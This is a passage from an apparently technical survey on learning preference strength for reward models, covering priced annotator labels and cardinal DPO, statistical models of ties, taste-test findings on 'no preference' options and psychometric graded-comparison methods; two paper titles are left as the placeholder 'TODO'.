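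Whitfill and Slocum consider one developer's preference, but real labels come from many people. Even if each person follows Bradley-Terry perfectly, a single model fitted to all their labels can misjudge what is best on average. Suppose A is better than B by 1 for 30% of users and worse by 0.3 for the other 70%. On average, A is better by 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.09. If each user picks A with probability σ(5 × gap), A still wins only 43% of comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher. The logistic curve flattens for large gaps, so the minority's strong preference counts for too little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that the pooled score reflects a particular way of combining people's preferences, which depends on the sampling and the loss, rather than a neutral human preference.

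Gölz and colleagues calculate the worst-case loss when each user makes only one comparison and utilities range from 0 to 1. If users choose the better option 99.3% of the time when the utility gap is as large as possible, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average utility, even with unlimited users. If they choose it only 73% of the time, the limit rises to 92%. Noisier choices are more useful here because they depend on only a short, nearly straight section of the logistic curve, so the average choice follows the average utility gap.

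These are worst cases. Gölz and colleagues also found that RLHF can fall much further short when training has to keep the model close to its starting point. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond that RLHF serves average utility decently if developers clip the rewards. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

### Asking annotators to name a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting preference strength directly, measured as the most that annotators would pay for the better response. Economists call this amount willingness to pay and have long used it to value goods.

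Amounts of money can be compared across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two sets of rewards represent the same preference over models exactly when one is a constant multiple of the other, plus an amount that may vary from prompt to prompt. The ratios between differences in reward therefore have to be right, even across prompts. Five dollars is five times one dollar on any prompt, but a response rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1. Whitfill and Slocum also show that RLHF would select the best available model if it had accurate payments for all pairs of responses to all prompts. Chambers and colleagues offer some theoretical support for the general approach. In their framework, the compensation a person would require to switch away from their choice measures what choosing well is worth to them, provided the compensation can be expressed in units of utility.

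Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave payments for more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 data and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In one pair with a high payment (6.34), the winner explained common data structures and the loser contained only a spreadsheet error code. In another with a low payment (0.13), both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", and the winner was a little more formal and informative.

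To train on these labels, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the DPO loss with

(d − w)²,

where w is the payment and d is still the difference in β log-ratios. At the start of training every d is 0, so ordinary DPO pulls equally hard on all pairs. Cardinal DPO, as they call their version, pulls in proportion to the payment, about 49 times as hard on the data structures pair as on the nuclear family pair. It also stops pulling once d reaches w, while ordinary DPO goes on widening the gap.

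On held-out pairs, cardinal DPO's reward differences predicted annotators' payments with 56% lower squared error than ordinary DPO's. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that payments contain information that Bradley-Terry fails to recover. But only cardinal DPO was trained to predict payments, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. Even if the amounts were random, a model trained on them could lower its squared error by learning their typical size. A correlation between the size of the reward difference and the size of the payment would have been more convincing, because it doesn't depend on either model's scale.

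They also observe that the payments cluster more tightly and have thinner tails than a logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This evidence is weak because the logistic curve describes how impressions of one pair vary, whereas their histogram combines thousands of different pairs. Reluctance to name large sums would also thin the tails.

### Three experiments with priced labels

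The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could judge the models as wholes. Annotators chose the better response to each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred. Because the training methods could adjust only each model's weight, ordinary DPO in effect counted the models' wins, while cardinal DPO added up the payments.

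| Method | Picked the preferred model, all 401 trials | Picked the preferred model, 48 trials where the methods differed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Cardinal DPO | 90.3% | 91.7% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because either pick counted as correct when the annotator had no preference. The percentages imply 12 such trials. In the other 36, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times. This is good evidence that payments help when preference strength changes the answer, but strength changed the answer in only 12% of trials, and counting wins was enough in most of the rest.

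Two features of the design probably inflate the result. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions and expanded this one after it looked promising. The same annotators supplied both the payments and the verdicts on the models, so the verdicts may partly reflect the habit of thinking in prices. The standard errors treat the 401 trials as independent even though a handful of people produced them.

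A simulation then tested the method in ordinary chatbot training. A reward model stood in for the human and scored the responses in each pair. Cardinal DPO was trained on the exact difference between the scores, and ordinary DPO only on which response scored higher. Both methods were used to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small open model, and cardinal DPO's responses had a 50% higher average reward. Cardinal DPO did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000, and its advantage was largest on pairs with large score differences.

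Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal labels would be worthwhile even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. The step counts support a figure closer to a seventh, and only if the labels are perfect. Real annotators make errors when they report strength, and in the experiment the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. The simulation also put ordinary DPO at a disadvantage because its labels always favored the higher-scoring response, which removed the choice noise from which Bradley-Terry is supposed to infer strength. The experiment therefore gives a rough upper limit on what strength labels could add.

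The last experiment repeated this training with the human payments.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
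| Wins on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Ordinary DPO and cardinal DPO ranked about the same number of held-out pairs correctly, and neither did much better than a coin toss. Cardinal DPO did better on the pairs that mattered more and clearly worse on style, as expected if training gave up small improvements for large ones, which the method is meant to do. But the evidence is thin. The style percentages match 6 out of 9 and 5 out of 9, so there may have been very few style pairs, and the results have no error bars. Depending on the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, accuracy ranged from 34% to 51% for ordinary DPO and from 34% to 65% for cardinal DPO. Cardinal DPO never did worse overall, but with swings that large, a gap of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance.

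Weighting the test by payment also favors the method that trained on payments. Claude's importance ratings are a more independent check, and by that measure the gain was 3 points. On Arena-Hard, cardinal DPO won 55% more often, but the win rate it improved on was very low. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

### How far to trust the payments

The annotators' payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum rely on a finding from experimental economics that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ greatly. If annotators overstated every amount by the same factor, the results would still hold, because only the ratios matter. An error that grows with the stakes would distort those ratios. Someone who offers 20 cents to fix a typo may offer only $10 for a warfarin warning worth $100 to the person who needs it, which shrinks the ratio from 500 to 50.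 The amounts are also limited by what the annotator knows, so the annotator who picked the tidier database answer would have no basis for naming a large sum.

Differences between annotators are harder to handle. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's payments by their standard deviation, and justify this with the theorem that multiplying all rewards by a constant is harmless. But the theorem only covers multiplying everyone's rewards by the same constant. If one annotator received mostly medical questions and another mostly trivia, the division would make the two batches look equally important. Part of the data also came from a different question, in which annotators valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

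Each training pair had only one annotator, so averaging couldn't reduce the noise in a payment. On a small set that several people labeled, they agreed about 67% of the time, only slightly more often than annotators on Anthropic's 2022 project.

### Can a language model name the price instead?

A developer who can't afford to ask people how much they would pay might ask a language model to estimate it. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, short descriptions of what a user wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. Some questions asked for the most the user would pay for one item. Others presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user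 indifferent. If a model answers that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, it should also answer that the user would be indifferent between them when the second costs $100 more.

Six models each answered 300 questions 15 times. Ford and colleagues divided the questions into nine groups by setting and user description. For each model and group, they found the set of dollar values that came closest to reproducing the model's average answers, then tested whether the remaining error was larger than chance would produce. It was larger in all nine groups for five models, and in four groups for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B. The typical error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels. A model's answers to the two kinds of question favored opposite offers in 1 to 6 of 48 comparisons, depending on the model.

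The sum of a model's answers about small changes didn't reliably match its direct answer about the whole change either. In a supplementary test with only four examples, Ford and colleagues split a change, such as a longer flight, into smaller and smaller stages and added up the model's answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the sum and the direct answer rose from 8% of the price with two stages to 36% with sixteen.

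An error of a few percent is harmless when the aim is to separate a typo from a dangerous medical mistake. The hotel results are more worrying because errors of that size could change how a developer ranks improvements of similar importance. But Ford and colleagues tested purchases, not chatbot responses, and collected no human answers. The amounts people say they would pay also depend on how a question is worded, so a language model might be no less consistent than the annotators it would replace. Consistency also wouldn't prove that a model is accurate, since it could give perfectly coherent prices that no user would accept.

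A similar test would work for responses to a single prompt, with either people or models. An annotator who would pay $2 to replace response C with B and $3 to replace B with A should be willing to pay about $5 to replace C with A. Whitfill and Slocum's quality checks didn't include this test.

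## What changes when annotators may answer "no difference"?

Pressing a third button marked "no difference" takes almost no thought, unlike naming a price, and it lets annotators give an answer that a binary label can't record. Chatbot Arena has two such buttons, "tie" and "both are bad". Ties make up 29.4% of one public release of its conversations, according to Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*. Ties are hard to interpret because annotators can have at least five reasons for declaring one.

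| Reason for the tie | Example | Likely effect of forcing a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | The two Canberra answers | A coin toss |
| A difference too small to notice | The annotator overlooks the misspelled "receive" | Nearly a coin toss, perhaps with a faint lean towards the better response |
| Both responses are bad | Each one invents a court case | One of the inventions becomes the chosen response |
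| Good in different ways | One is brief and the other thorough | A matter of taste looks like a difference in quality |
| Avoiding effort | The annotator doesn't read the long database answers | A careless click, perhaps on the tidier response |

When annotators who see no difference must still choose, their choices do limited damage if they are random. Each one shifts the scores towards the response the annotator happened to click, and over thousands of similar pairs these shifts cancel out. They don't cancel out if undecided annotators rely on a visible feature such as length, because the reward model then learns to score longer answers higher. When annotators must choose between two bad responses, they may well pick the less bad one, but the label doesn't show the developer that neither was acceptable.

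Arbitrary winners also appear in data labeled by AI models. UltraFeedback is a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 scores the responses, and a popular version of it keeps one winner and one loser per prompt. Guo and colleagues found that 12.1% of the pairs in that version had identical scores. In one such pair, both responses correctly describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave each response 8.5, yet the dataset lists one as preferred.

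### Two models of a tie

Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model give ties a probability of their own. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published theirs in 1967. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount, Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges can't detect a difference below some threshold of perception. Their model is the ordered logit with three levels, in which an impression between −log θ and log θ produces a tie. This gives

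P(A wins) = σ(d − log θ)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins).

When θ = 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Otherwise, equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one third when θ = 2. With the same θ and d = 3, A wins with probability σ(3 − 0.69) = 90.9%, B wins with probability σ(−3 − 0.69) = 2.4%, and they tie the remaining 6.6% of the time.

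Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a principle about choice instead of a limit on perception. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same whatever other options are available, including a tie button. Davidson kept those odds at e raised to the power d, and made ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths. In terms of d, the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

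A wins : B wins : tie = e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : δ,

where δ sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, list the model's properties. Equal items tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), so δ = 1 also gives one third. Among the answers that name a winner, A wins with probability σ(d), exactly as in Bradley-Terry. To fit the model, a statistician needs only the total number of ties and each item's wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

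With θ = 2 and δ = 1, the values used in the table below, the two models give the same probabilities for equal responses but differ when one response is better. The last four columns give the d that a plain Bradley-Terry model would estimate from unlimited labels if the developer replaced ties with coin tosses or discarded them.

| True d | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson | Coin tosses, Rao-Kupper | Coin tosses, Davidson | Ties discarded, Rao-Kupper | Ties discarded, Davidson |
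|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 31% | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7% | 18% | 2.80 | 1.93 | 3.62 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 1% | 8% | 4.78 | 3.08 | 5.68 | 5.00 |

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) derives the error caused by breaking ties with a coin toss under the Rao-Kupper model. Breaking ties this way always shrinks the estimated difference, by at most log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)]. That limit is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. In Davidson's model the error has no limit, because ties stay fairly common even when one response is much better, and half of them are counted as wins for the worse response.

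The best way to handle ties in binary training depends on which model fits the annotators. If Davidson's model fits, discarding ties is harmless but forcing annotators to choose does harm. If Rao and Kupper's model fits, discarding ties exaggerates every difference, while forcing a choice does no harm as long as annotators follow their faint impressions instead of choosing at random. Data could help decide between the models, because on pairs where A takes 95% of the answers that name a winner, Rao-Kupper predicts about 11% ties and Davidson about 18%.

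Tie models need an extra parameter, which is a minor drawback unless annotators' thresholds differ widely. They also handle only three levels of answer, but adding thresholds to the Rao-Kupper model removes that limit. A more serious limitation is that both models depend only on the reward difference, d. Two equally excellent responses and two equally terrible ones both have a d of 0, so neither model can represent "both are bad".

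### What taste testers learned from identical samples

Food and drink testers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "no preference" option. The statistician N. T. Gridgeman concluded in 1959 that allowing ties rarely helps when testing whether two products differ, but is essential when surveying what a population prefers.

Suppose 20% of people prefer product A and the other 80% don't care. If the indifferent people choose at random, a forced-choice survey gives A 60% of the vote. A population in which 60% love A and 40% love B produces the same result. Giving everyone A would disappoint nobody in the first population but 40% of the second. A developer choosing a chatbot's default style faces the same problem.

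Gridgeman's advice about tests also holds up when ties are rare. If 10% of people are undecided between two nearly equal products, a forced-choice test needs about 10% more participants than a test that lets undecided people abstain and excludes them from the analysis. Allowing abstentions becomes worthwhile when ties are common. With a third undecided, the forced-choice test needs 50% more participants if the undecided choose at random, and 18% more if they follow a faint but real impression, as the Rao-Kupper model assumes.

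These figures depend on people who have no preference saying so. Researchers have checked this by giving people identical samples and offering a "no preference" option. In 1980, Ennis and Collins mailed consumers two cigarettes from the same production run. Forty percent preferred one, 40% preferred the other, and only 20% reported no preference. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, a majority of consumers also reported preferences between identical samples. The test may create some of these preferences, because being asked to compare two things suggests that they differ.

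Taste researchers have tried two remedies. One is to remove people who state a preference between identical products. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe using identical pairs to identify consumers who avoid the "no preference" option. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* reports that such screening often leaves only 20–35% of the sample, while unusual instructions and questions, designed to remove the pressure to find a difference, kept 80–90%. The other remedy is to keep everyone and use answers about an identical pair as the baseline for answers about a real one. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues provide statistical tests for this comparison in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*. The baseline has to come from a similar product, because the share of false preferences varies between products.

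Group results can still be useful when some individual preferences are false. Lam, King and colleagues (2018) gave 90 consumers two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks, using three test formats. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any format, and individuals often contradicted themselves, but the group preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time. A procedure from ASTM, which publishes technical standards, lets testers either force a choice or offer a "no preference" option.

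A developer can estimate the tie parameter directly by having people compare identical samples. If 20% of people declare a tie between identical cigarettes, then θ = 1.5 or δ = 0.5. Annotators would notice two copies of the same text, so a chatbot developer would need a pair of close paraphrases instead, like the Canberra answers. The 20% figure may not apply to chatbots, because readers, unlike smokers, can go back to a sample they have finished.

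People who run annotation projects usually worry that annotators will overuse ties, because someone paid per comparison can press "tie" every time without reading anything. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, for example, doesn't allow ties. The taste tests suggest that people underuse the option, but those participants only had to eat a chip, while annotators may have to compare two long explanations of a database failure.

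With θ = 2, allowing "no difference" adds about 18% to the Fisher information in a label on an evenly matched pair. This gain disappears if annotators use the option to skip about 16% of the pairs they would otherwise have judged properly. But removing the option doesn't make lazy annotators read the responses. If they would click at random instead, forcing a choice only replaces recognizable ties with noise. Hidden checks with obviously different responses would catch both skipping and random clicking.

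### Draws between chatbots

Chatbot leaderboards score draws much as chess does. If a strong model draws with a weak one, the strong model's rating falls and the weak model's rises. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this practice in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using about 160,000 human votes from three Arena datasets, 30–40% of which were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings.

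Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions, even though the outcomes to predict still included draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo (the chess rating system), 1.1% for an online Bradley-Terry model, and 0.7% and 0.5% for two other rating systems. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data. The gain is still small; on a dataset of search assistants, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%.

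Tang and colleagues argue that draws reflect the prompt more than the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 votes for difficulty and objectivity, and found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no relation to draws, except that draws were slightly less likely in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps.

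That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Rao-Kupper model also predicts that the tie rate barely changes with the rating gap when the gap is small. With θ = 2, a gap of 100 Elo points, enough for the stronger chatbot to win 64% of games if draws weren't allowed, lowers the tie rate only from 33% to 31%. The finding about easy prompts is more useful. If two chatbots both name the right capital, the draw is good evidence that their answers are equally good but poor evidence that the chatbots are equally capable. A reward model scores answers, so the argument for ignoring draws on a leaderboard doesn't apply to training.

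Tang and colleagues also work with only three outcomes, which leaves no separate option for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) show why the distinction matters in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a study of 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. Within a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

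The share of ordinary ties didn't change. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the remaining wins stayed flat. People seem to have ranked the answers as before while becoming less willing to accept either. Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe this with a threshold r, where a voter rejects both answers if the better one's perceived quality is below r. A reward difference can't express that rule, because the rule depends on how good the answers are and not on the gap between them.

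Harder questions could also produce this rise, but it persisted when Chen, Zheng and Zhu controlled for the prompt's language, content and difficulty, though the vote log contained only summary tags and no prompt text. The rise also appeared within individual voters, at 1.90 points a month, which is evidence against the explanation that harsher people joined the site. However, the log identifies voters by network address, so some of these "individuals" are probably households or offices.

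Merging the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons would make this change of standards look like a change in the models. Suppose the stronger model takes 60% of the votes that name a winner and ordinary ties stay at 15%. If each tie and each "both are bad" vote counts as half a win, the rise in "both are bad" votes from 15.5% to 23.3% shrinks the fitted d from 0.28 to 0.25. The distortion is modest, but keeping the buttons separate avoids it without any drawback.

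### Do ties improve training?

Developers often discard near-ties. Meta's Llama 3 team left pairs of similar responses out of its DPO training. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether such pairs are useful, but constructed the ties instead of collecting them from annotators. For Chinese-English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries, they trained a DPO model on existing human comparisons and called the pair with the smallest reward difference for each prompt a tie.

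They then replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with Rao-Kupper (θ = 3) or Davidson (δ = 2), so that equal responses would tie half the time. A clear pair still pushes d up, while a tied pair pulls it back towards zero. Ordinary DPO got worse when they added the tied pairs with one response marked as the winner, but the tie-aware versions didn't. The tie-aware versions performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and drifted less from the starting model.

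The clearest benefit was on the tied pairs. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs, the reward differences between near-equal translations averaged about zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model gave one of two similar translations a much higher reward more or less arbitrarily. The Rao-Kupper version reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. These experiments suggest that ties help prevent false confidence, but show little sign that they improve the output. The clear and tied pairs were also constructed as opposite extremes, whereas human annotators would supply many cases in between.

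Guo and colleagues' method, TODO, is also DPO with the Rao-Kupper formula. They write α for log θ and usually set it to 0.5. In their main experiments, a tie is a pair of UltraFeedback responses to which GPT-4 gave equal scores. TODO generally beat ordinary DPO, but on Mistral-7B most of its advantage can't have come from ties. With no ties in the training data, the model averaged 71.0 on six language and reasoning benchmarks after TODO and 66.2 after DPO. Making 20% of the pairs ties raised TODO's average only to 71.2. Without ties, TODO's loss is −log σ(d − α), which is DPO with a fixed margin. The DPO baseline may also have been poorly tuned, since Mistral-7B had scored 69.3 before any preference training. On Llama 3 8B, the other model tested, the two methods differed by less than one point throughout.

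Guo and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment using Chatbot Arena votes, in which people declared the ties. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs and scores on MT-Bench, a chatbot test that a GPT-4 model marks out of 10.

| Method | Accuracy, no ties | Accuracy, 17% ties | MT-Bench, no ties | MT-Bench, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% | 5.50 | 5.71 |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% | 5.52 | 5.83 |
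| TODO, α = 0.2 | 77.0% | 77.9% | 5.53 | 5.58 |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% | 5.69 | 5.78 |
| TODO, α = 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% | 5.48 | 5.51 |

Including human ties raised accuracy at three of the four settings and lowered it at the fourth. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,500 pairs. At that size, each would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so most of these changes could be chance. Ordinary DPO's MT-Bench score also rose when the data included ties. The best setting, α = 0.1, is an odd description of annotators because it implies that even equally good responses tie only 5% of the time, while 17% of the training pairs were ties. Here α is probably more useful as a tuning parameter than as a measure of the annotators' threshold for calling a tie.

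Liu and colleagues used language models to find ties in Anthropic's 2022 data. Llama 3 70B labeled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as equally good, and Qwen2 72B labeled 3,553. These were too few to affect training much, so Liu and colleagues built training sets with larger shares of ties. The tie-aware model's win rate against ordinary DPO rose with that share, and was well above 50% when every pair was a tie. But ordinary DPO was a weak baseline then, because it had only doubtful winners to learn from. Their choice of θ = 5 is also hard to reconcile with the labels. It implies that equal responses tie two thirds of the time, which fits a tie rate of 2% only if most pairs have a d above 5. Liu and colleagues say their main limitation is the lack of human-labeled ties.

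In *When Labelers Stay Silent* (ICML 2026), small language models compared responses and could declare a tie when they couldn't tell which was better. Training on their labels produced better-aligned models than training on forced choices by large language models or human experts. The small models may have had the advantage because they could abstain and the experts couldn't, so the result doesn't show that they judge better than people. The method also sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad", which restores some of the information about absolute quality that a reward difference leaves out.

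## How does psychometrics measure degrees of preference?

Psychometrics is the science of measuring abilities, attitudes and preferences. Psychometricians, statisticians and economists have developed several ways to learn how strongly someone prefers one thing to another.

| Design | What the respondent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Graded comparison | Compares two items on ordered levels | "Is A much better than B, slightly better, or about the same?" |
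| Separate ratings | Scores each item on its own | "How good is A, from 1 to 7?" |
| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and worst of a small set | "Which of these four answers is best, and which is worst?" |
| Comparison of differences | Judges which of two gaps is larger | "Is A's lead over B larger than C's lead over D?" |

Researchers can measure how strongly someone prefers one item to another by subtracting separate ratings of the two, or they can ask for the strength directly, in a graded comparison. Market researchers often use a version in which people divide a fixed number of points between two products. De Beuckelaer, Toonen and Davidov (2013), in *On the optimal number of scale points in graded paired comparisons*, had 122 students at Dutch universities choose between brands of bottled water. About three weeks later, the students divided five, seven, nine or eleven points between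 the same brands. De Beuckelaer and colleagues concluded that researchers could use nine or seven points instead of eleven with only minor losses.

An odd number of points can't be split evenly between two brands, so indifferent people have to favor one, and their answers may be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). De Beuckelaer and colleagues cite a 14-country survey using eleven points in which 27.8% of respondents gave at least one circular set of answers. The share ranged from 10.2% in the Netherlands to 44.4% in the United Kingdom.

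In best-worst choice, which Jordan Louviere developed in the late 1980s, people pick the best and worst responses from a set. With four responses, the two picks settle the order of five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. A common model makes the probability of picking i as best and j as worst proportional to e raised to the power r(i) − r(j), as if people looked for the pair with the widest gap in r. The answers are still ordinal, so any preference strength has to be inferred from how consistently people choose, and the doubts about recovering strength from binary labels apply here too.

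### Two models for graded comparisons

*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes two ways to turn grades into scores. One is the cumulative logit model, which is another name for the ordered logit. In this model, for any level of preference, the odds that A is better by at least that much are e^(2d) times the odds that B is better by at least that much.

The adjacent-category logit model compares neighboring levels instead. If the levels run from a strong preference for B up to a strong preference for A, then

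log[P(level k + 1) / P(level k)] = a_k + d,

where a_k reflects how popular the two levels are in general. Each step towards A multiplies the odds by e^d. On a seven-level scale, a mild preference for A is two steps from a mild preference for B, so the odds between them are e^(2d). For moderate preferences they are e^(4d), and for strong preferences e^(6d). With only two levels, both models reduce to Bradley-Terry.

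Agresti applied them to an experiment published in 1958, in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in all ten pairs. They could report a strong, moderate or mild preference for either ribbon, or no preference. These are the answers for ribbons 3 and 4, with the numbers each model predicts:

| Answer | Secretaries | Cumulative model | Adjacent-category model |
|---|---|---|---|
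| Strong preference for 3 | 12 | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| Moderate preference for 3 | 13 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| Mild preference for 3 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| No preference | 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Mild preference for 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Moderate preference for 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Strong preference for 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the adjacent-category model, ribbon 3 scores 0.270 and ribbon 4 scores −0.340, so d is 0.61. The odds in favor of ribbon 3 are 3.4 among mild preferences, 11.5 among moderate ones and 38.9 among strong ones. The cumulative model gives a d of 1.94, which implies that the odds of ribbon 3 being better by at least a given amount are about 48 times the same odds for ribbon 4. The two values of d aren't comparable because d has a different meaning in each model.

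The levels may not be evenly spaced. In the cumulative model, "mild" covers impressions between 0.37 and 0.83, while "moderate" covers those from 0.83 to 2.40. Agresti also let the adjacent-category model estimate the spacing. With "strong" fixed at 3, the estimates were 1.93 for "mild" and 2.32 for "moderate", instead of the evenly spaced 1 and 2. This version fitted hardly any better, so 300 answers weren't enough to tell which spacing was right.

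An older method, Henry Scheffé's 1952 analysis, assumes the spacing between levels by numbering them, for example from −3 to 3, and estimates average preferences by least squares. Agresti notes that it ranks the items in the same order as the adjacent-category model with the same numbers. However, it treats the answers as normally distributed with constant variance, which poorly describes a pair on which almost everybody picks the top level.

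The secretaries' grades made no visible difference to the test of whether all five ribbons are equally good. In the cumulative model, the test statistic is 82.7, where larger values mean stronger evidence of a difference. If we discard the 43 "no preference" answers, ignore the strengths and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining 257 choices, the statistic is about 83. We would expect the grades to give an improvement of 30% or more, based on the Fisher information calculation. With only 30 secretaries, the lack of improvement could be chance, but the theoretical gain may not show up in practice.

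These calculations also treat all the answers as independent, even though every secretary judged every pair. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes dependence between one person's comparisons as a more realistic assumption. Agresti analyzed a taste test in which 53 students compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi. The evidence that the drinks differed was significant when he treated the answers as independent (p = 0.02), but not when he allowed for dependence (p = 0.18). Treating preference labels as independent could exaggerate the evidence in the same way when a few annotators supply thousands of them.

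### Measuring strength without numbers

Comparing differences avoids the spacing problem because there are no levels. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proved that such comparisons can be enough to build a cardinal scale. They start from a person who can rank all the items and can also say, for any two pairs, which pair is further apart. If these judgments satisfy eleven axioms, there is a utility function u such that the gap between x and y is no larger than the gap between z and w exactly when

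|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ |u(z) − u(w)|.

Any other function that works has the form a·u + b, where a > 0, so only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

It may seem surprising that numbers can come out of judgments that contain none. The trick is repeated halving:

1. Give the worst response a score of 0 and the best a score of 100. This fixes the zero point and the unit.
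2. Find a response whose gap to the worst equals its gap to the best. Its score has to be 50.
3. Find the responses halfway between 0 and 50 and halfway between 50 and 100. They score 25 and 75.
4. Continue until the steps are as fine as necessary, then place every other response between two of them.

Some axioms require comparisons between gaps to be consistent. For example, if one gap is no larger than a second, and the second is no larger than a third, the first can't be larger than the third. Others guarantee that the halving works. One requires a midpoint between any two items, and another requires that enough small steps can cross any gap.

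The midpoint axiom can't hold for a small set of items, as Suppes and Winet acknowledge. With only a few responses, comparisons narrow the range of possible scores but don't determine them exactly. Suppose the worst response scores 0 and the best scores 100. If the best is further from the middle one than the middle one is from the worst, the middle one scores below 50. More responses and comparisons narrow the range further.

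To observe these judgments in people's choices, Suppes and Winet also imagined giving a housewife a toaster and a waxer, then letting her swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which swap she considers the bigger improvement. Annotators could similarly choose which of two bad responses they would rather replace with its better alternative, the one that omits the warfarin warning or the one that misspells "receive". They don't have to name a price, and the two pairs of responses can come from different prompts.

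This challenged the doctrine that preferences only rank options and that choices can reveal nothing more, which Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call ordinalism in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. The economist R. G. D. Allen argued in 1935 that people could compare the strengths of their preferences only by introspection. Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend Suppes's approach, but point out several problems. A person's choice of swap may depend on how well the new appliance goes with what they already have. If both swaps are for the worse, the experimenter has to force the person to accept one, which makes the choice less trustworthy. Suppes apparently never ran the experiment.

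Baccelli and Mongin are more critical of measuring preference differences by choice frequencies. They repeat an objection from the statistician Leonard Savage, adapted here to chatbots. Suppose z is a formal answer, y is the same answer with a typo, and x is a chatty answer. An annotator picks x over y 52% of the time and z over x 52% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, z should then beat y only 54% of the time. But the annotator would pick z almost every time, since it is the same text without the typo. The log-odds of people's choices therefore may not add up the way utility differences must.

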